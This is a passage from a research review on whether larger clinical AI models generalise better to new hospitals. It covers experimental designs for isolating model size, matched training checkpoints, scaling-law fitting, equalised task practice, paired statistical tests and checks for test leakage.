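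The tube labels had an equally large effect. Ilse and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract from each report which tubes were present, and gave MedImageInsight those labels as additional text. Without any additional images or parameters, this shortened the average distance on another dataset, RANZCR-CLiP, from 41.1 to 36.5, but it made no difference to findings at the Mayo Clinic. The reports often omit tubes or barely describe them, so they alone had given the model little training signal about where tubes run.

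These public tests are only partly external because, as in the EEG benchmarks, the team trained and tested each head on images from the same dataset. The scores therefore don't measure how well a finished classifier from the Mayo Clinic would do at another hospital.

### New patients or new hospitals

The four medical studies that report clinical scores differ in what they varied and where they tested it:

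| Study | Sizes compared | Data across sizes | Where the test cases came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | 3 | More tokens for larger models | The same health systems |
| Japanese claims | 5 | Same patients | The same 32 hospitals |
| Lang1 | 3 | Same sources for the main models | The same health system in a later year, and a Boston hospital for the 1B model only |
| MedImageInsight and RAD-DINO | 1 of each | Not applicable | The same institution, and public datasets with newly trained heads |

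Only Lang1 measures how well a finished model transfers from one institution to another, and it tests only one model size. Comet and the Japanese models show that larger models reach a lower loss, and often better scores, on new patients from hospitals in the training data. The X-ray study shows that continued training can make an encoder of fixed size more or less useful on another dataset. None of the four studies tests whether performance drops less for a larger model than for a smaller one at a new hospital when both have had the same training.

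## Which comparisons can separate size from training

To find out whether larger models lose less performance at a new hospital, researchers need to test models that differ only in size on data from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Few teams can afford to pretrain several large models, so most use checkpoints that others have released. How researchers set up the comparison determines what they can learn about size from those checkpoints.

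### Five designs

The table ranks five designs by how directly they isolate the effect of size.

| Design | What it isolates | Assumption | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several sizes trained on identical data | Size, under that recipe | The data and settings suit every size | The largest model may need more data |
| Checkpoints of different sizes, matched on tokens | Size, at that point in training | Both sizes saw the same data and are at similar points in their schedules | The learning rates may differ, and longer training could reverse the ranking |
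| Two-by-two of size and adaptation | Adaptation at each size, and its interaction with size | Both sizes had the same adaptation | MedGemma 4B trained on images and the text-only 27B model did not |
| One size before and after continued training | The continued training | Test conditions stayed the same | Google changed its prompts for MedGemma 1.5 |
| Two sizes from one release | Only the combined effect of size and recipe | Any differences in recipe are unimportant | Gemma 3 27B saw 3.5 times as many tokens as the 4B model |

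The Colombian study and most other clinical comparisons of size use the design in the bottom row, which leaves more unknowns than equations.

Training every size on identical data is the best of the five comparisons, but a fixed amount of data may not suit every size. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives the example of Google's PaLM 540B, which had too little training for its size. Comparing it with a smaller PaLM model would understate what the extra parameters could do. Giving the large model more data would fix that, but the models would then differ in both size and training. A study should therefore specify whether "the effect of size" means the effect of extra parameters on the same data, or of extra parameters together with the data needed to use them well.

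Comparing checkpoints at the same token count is useful when models of different sizes were trained on different numbers of tokens. If a 4B model saw 4T tokens and a 27B model saw 14T, researchers could compare the finished 4B model with the 27B model's checkpoint at 4T. This puts the 27B model at a slight disadvantage, because only the 4B model would have reached the end of its schedule, where the learning rate falls.

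A two-by-two comparison of model size and continued training can be affected by any other differences between the two general models it starts from. It would be much stronger if those models were matched checkpoints. Researchers could take checkpoints of two sizes trained on the same number of tokens, train a copy of each further on the same notes from one hospital, and test all four models at another hospital.

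### Open suites

Matched checkpoints are available only if developers save and publish them. *Pythia* (2023) introduced an early suite with such checkpoints, for models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) describes eight model sizes trained on the same data in the same order, each for 143,000 steps. Each step used 2.1 million tokens, so by step 50,000 a model of any size had trained on about 105 billion tokens. According to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), each model has 154 checkpoints, and on several simple tasks, models of different sizes tended to acquire an ability after a similar number of tokens.

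Because the Pythia models were trained on the same data, a result that barely changes with size is easier to interpret. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which tested how these models handle ambiguous words, the 410M model did nearly as well as the 12B model, and a difference in pretraining data can't have hidden an advantage of size. Even an open suite needs checking, though. The memorisation study left out the 2.8B model because its checkpoints might not match the published data order.

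Pythia is now very old. *Olmo 3* (2025) introduced a more capable pair, at 7B and 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI. It also names Stanford's Marin and another suite, Apertus, as fully open, meaning that their developers publish the training data as well as the models. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) lists Olmo 3 checkpoints that match on tokens:

| Training tokens | 7B step | 32B step |
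|---|---|---|
| About 8.4 billion | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| About 50 billion | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| About 500 billion | 119,000 | 60,000 |
| About 2 trillion | 476,838 | 238,000 |
| About 4 trillion | 954,000 | 477,000 |
| End of the first stage | 1,413,814 | 656,000 |

The 32B model processed twice as many tokens per step, so checkpoints with equal step numbers would differ twofold in training data. The last row does not match on tokens either, because by the same arithmetic the 7B model had trained on about 5.9T tokens by the end of this stage and the 32B model on about 5.5T. At 4T tokens, the 7B model had completed 67% of its steps and the 32B model 73%, so their learning rates may have been at different points in the schedule.

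The Olmo developers also publish checkpoints from later training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists versions saved after fine-tuning on examples, after preference training and at the end of training. Testing each version at a new hospital would show which stage helps or harms a model of fixed size. But the listed 7B assistant belongs to Olmo 3 and the 32B assistant to a later release, Olmo 3.1, so comparing those two would again mix the effects of size and training.

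Nobody seems to have published a clinical test that compares matched checkpoints from Pythia, Olmo 3, Marin or Apertus, although a larger study may include one.

The base and large Clinical-T5 models are fairly close to a matched clinical pair. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* reports that the base model trained on 40 billion tokens of hospital notes and the large one on 38 billion, counting repeats. However, the paper's tests come from the same hospital database as those notes. Ma and colleagues tested both sizes on external messages from people with HIV, but used a different fine-tuning method for each. Repeating that test with full fine-tuning at both sizes would be a fairly easy way to learn something about the effect of size.

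### Bounding the effect of extra data

Without matched checkpoints, researchers may still be able to limit how much of a gap could be due to size. In this invented example, a large model scores 10 points above a small one at a new hospital, but it also trained on more tokens. Experiments on similar models suggest that the extra tokens are worth between 2 and 6 points:

10 − 6 = 4
10 − 2 = 8

This leaves 4 to 8 points for the remaining differences, which include distillation and later training as well as size. Those points would measure the effect of size only if the models differed in nothing else.

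If distillation also raised the small model's score by 0 to 3 points, the gap would have been wider without it, so the range for the effect of size becomes 4 to 11 points. If the large model also had extra later training worth 0 to 5 points, the range becomes −1 to 11, and the result no longer shows that size helped. Sampling error in the original 10-point gap would widen the range further.

The answer is accurate only if the estimate of 2 to 6 is, so that estimate should come from models of similar size on a similar clinical task. Meta's annealing data helped its 8B model but not its 405B model, so a value measured at one size may be wrong at another.

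### Fitting many families at once

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studies scaling across many model families without training any models. It applies principal component analysis to benchmark scores from 77 pretrained models in 21 families, summarising each model's scores in a few numbers. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three together captured about 97%.

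They call these numbers capabilities. For each one, S, they relate a model's value to its training computation, C:

S = θ_f · log C + ν_f

The slope θ_f and starting level ν_f belong to family f, so families can differ in how efficiently they turn computation into capability. Another equation, shared by all families, predicts the error rate E on a more complex task. With a single capability it is

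log(E / (1 − E)) = β · S + α

This corrects for some differences between families. A family with unusually good training data gets a higher ν_f, so its advantage does not count as an effect of computation. Ruan and colleagues also used the method to predict accurately, from weaker models alone, how GPT-4 would perform on tasks that require a model to act as an agent.

It does not separate size from data, however. The team uses the six-operations rule, C = 6ND, so

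log C = log 6 + log N + log D

The method assumes that doubling the parameters has the same effect as doubling the tokens. Within one family, an 8B model trained on 8T tokens and a 16B model trained on 4T would have the same predicted capability. Separate terms for parameters and tokens would help only if the two varied independently. The method also assumes that a family has a consistent training recipe, which fails if its developer distils only the small models.

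Using this approach for hospitals would require a reliable link between general benchmark scores and external clinical scores. Kim and Yoon's results suggest that the link may be weak.

Fitted trends can also depend on choices that papers don't report. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that 15 did not explain how they counted parameters or training computation. Two influential studies disagreed about how much data a larger model needs, and later researchers traced much of the disagreement to which parameters each study counted and how each set the learning rate.

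### Giving every model the same practice

Some models score higher because they have had more practice with the format of a test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured this in 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · recent

Here r is the score from guessing, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and "recent" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is how much higher recent models score than older ones at equal computation. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K's mathematics problems.

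The team then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 problems for GSM8K. Recent models' lead fell to half a point on both. Results on two other benchmarks suggest that recent models had become better at multiple-choice tests without gaining knowledge. They led by 11 or 12 points when the questions came with lettered options, but had no clear lead when the test checked which answer each model gave the highest probability.

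A lack of training on the task can also hide an effect of size. Every Pythia model scored no better than chance on MMLU, so size appeared to have no effect. After fine-tuning, their scores rose with computation at about the same rate as those of two newer model families.

Frydman-Gani and colleagues in effect made this correction by fine-tuning all eleven models on the same Colombian notes. This makes unequal training on the task a less likely explanation for their result, but the models still differ in pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B nearly matched Llama 2 70B after fine-tuning. The two models required similar amounts of computation because the smaller one was trained on far more data. Giving models the same fine-tuning does not control for this trade-off between size and pretraining data.

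Another weakness is that results depend on the choice of practice data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by over 16 points depending on the source. Their alternative uses reinforcement learning on a single labelled example to teach the model the format. The model then practises on the test questions without seeing the answers, and earns a reward when its answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts.

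They tried this on MIMIC-CDM, a set of diagnostic cases from hospital records. Gemma 3 1B rose from 21.9% to 42.3%, and MedGemma 4B from 69.4% to 86%. The gap between them shrank only from 47.5 to 43.7 points, so unfamiliarity with the task probably explains little of it. The comparison can't separate the effects of size and medical training on the rest of the gap.

The method can also fail badly without the labelled example. A 1.5B model trained that way learned to make its answers agree by diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of them. Equal practice does not remove every gain from later training, because models distilled from DeepSeek R1 still did better on mathematics.

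A hospital that plans to use a model as released should test it as released. Further training might even make transfer worse, since fine-tuning GPT models on more examples lowered their effective robustness in Awadalla and colleagues' study.

### Cases, training runs and hospitals

When two models answer the same cases, a paired test gives a more precise comparison than two separate error bars. Suppose that a large and a small model each answer 1,000 cases at a new hospital:

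| | Small model right | Small model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Large model right | 720 | 80 |
| Large model wrong | 50 | 150 |

The large model scores 80% and the small one 77%. Treating the two scores as independent gives the 3-point difference a standard error of 1.8 points, so it could easily be chance. But the models disagree about correctness on only 130 cases, and the other 870 say nothing about which is better. With b = 80 and c = 50, the paired standard error is

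√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(130 − 0.9) / 1,000 ≈ 1.1 points

The difference is now 2.6 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that this large model beats this small one at this hospital.

A difference in score between one large model and one small model isn't yet evidence about the effect of size, because training either model again with a different random seed would change its score. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (2018) warns against comparing only the best run of each method. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above a typical one. A team that compares the best of ten runs of its large model with a single run of its small model could mistake this gap for an effect of size. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) adds that each model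 should get the same amount of tuning.

Repeating pretraining is usually too expensive, but Pythia includes models that its developers trained nine more times with different seeds. These runs show how much scores vary by chance when size and recipe are fixed. Repeating only the test doesn't measure this variation. For example, the three seeds in the Olmo 3 introspection study changed the test passages but not the models' initial weights.

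The comparison also needs to be repeated across hospitals. If the large model's lead at five hospitals is 6, 4, 5, −1 and 1 points, with 1,000 cases at each, the average is again 3. Pooling all 5,000 cases gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 4 points, but that interval applies only to these five hospitals. For hospitals in general, the five leads are the data, and their spread gives a 95% interval of about −0.6 to 6.6 points. The large model is clearly better on average at these five hospitals, but it might not be better elsewhere.

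Mixed-effects models extend this reasoning to many models and datasets. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, used them to compare search models on 30 datasets, treating the datasets as a sample from a wider population. For hospitals, a simple version would be

score = model average + hospital difficulty + model-hospital fit + noise

The fit term allows a model's advantage to vary between hospitals. A study with one external hospital can't distinguish it from the model's average.

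Models of different sizes from one family, as in the Colombian study, are not independent cases either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accounted for this by clustering standard errors by family.

### Choosing a model on familiar data

How researchers choose a model can also affect whether size appears to help. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) studied how well models predict things like flight delays, weather and bank fraud from tables of data. None of their eight datasets is clinical, but most of the external test cases come from a later period than the training data, which makes them somewhat like a hospital's future patients.

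The team trained 95,700 small neural networks, each with about 10,000 to 10 million parameters. On in-domain tests, larger networks did better on almost every dataset, and their advantage grew with more training data. On the shifted tests, extra parameters brought little or no consistent gain, and about 100,000 parameters were enough for the best results on most datasets. A developer using only in-domain scores would therefore have chosen much larger networks with no clear benefit on the shifted tests.

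Another experiment varied only the validation data used to tune each model and decide when to stop training. This made little difference with small training sets. From around a million training examples, however, networks chosen on in-domain data sometimes kept improving in-domain while getting worse on shifted data. This was clearest for weather, flight delays and cooking times. When networks were chosen on shifted data instead, their performance on shifted data generally held steady or improved. LightGBM, the decision-tree method, was less sensitive to the choice of validation data.

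The problem may be milder in medicine, because few hospitals have a million labelled examples for one task. But when Rubachev and colleagues made the shift stronger, adding training data also reduced the external performance of TabPFN, a pretrained model that takes labelled examples as context, in smaller datasets. Adding examples from the new conditions improved its scores but did not prevent the decline.

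The medical equivalent would be to train at one hospital, choose the model size and stopping point at another, and test at a third. Using the same external hospital for both choosing and testing would inflate the final score.

### What each claim needs

| Claim | Comparison needed | Need to isolate size? |
|---|---|---|
| "Choose this model for this hospital" | Candidates tested on the hospital's own recent cases, in the form staff would use | No |
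| "This release is better" | Both releases tested under the same conditions on several datasets | No |
| "Size caused it" | Sizes with the same recipe, repeated training runs and several external hospitals | Yes |
| "A larger future model will generalise better" | A trend that correctly predicted external scores for larger models before anyone tested them | Only if the future recipe may change |
| "The model has gained a general capability" | Gains on unfamiliar tasks, formats and hospitals | No |

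A hospital choosing a model needs a paired comparison on its own cases, along with the cost of each model and the harm its errors could cause. If a newer 4B model beats an older 27B model in that comparison, the hospital doesn't need to separate the effects of size and training to decide which to buy.

Developers' reports are often weak evidence that a release is better. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open models and found that only eight reran the competing models under the same set-up. Twenty-two copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports, so differences in testing could explain part of a release's lead. Only eight included any third-party evaluation.

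Test leakage can undermine all five claims. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks for it thoroughly by comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. A clinical team should also check for patients who appear in both sets. Outsiders can't run these checks on Gemma or Qwen because the training data are not public, so they would have to test on notes that never left the hospital or that clinicians wrote after training ended. Leakage can still bias a comparison between two sizes trained on identical data, because the larger model may memorise more of any leaked text.

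Prompts need a similar check, because longer reasoning nearly removed the performance gap between the smaller and larger general Gemma models on the Israeli board questions. Researchers can choose the best prompt for each model on separate cases, as Jeong and colleagues did, and then report whether the gap remains with several other prompts.

A claim that size caused a gain needs a matched recipe and all of these checks. A prediction about future models needs different evidence, because a trend can be useful even if nobody knows its cause. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted equations in advance so that they could be tested on later models. The Comet team also left its largest model out when fitting its curves, but used only patients from familiar health systems. There is no agreed limit on how far such trends extend, and only 13 of the 51 papers in the scaling-law survey trained a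 model with more than 2 billion parameters.

A general capability should hold up when the form of the test changes. The recent models that led on multiple-choice questions, but not on the same questions without answer options, do not meet this requirement. Neither does MedGemma 1.5 4B, which improved a lot on artificial patient records but very little on real discharge summaries.
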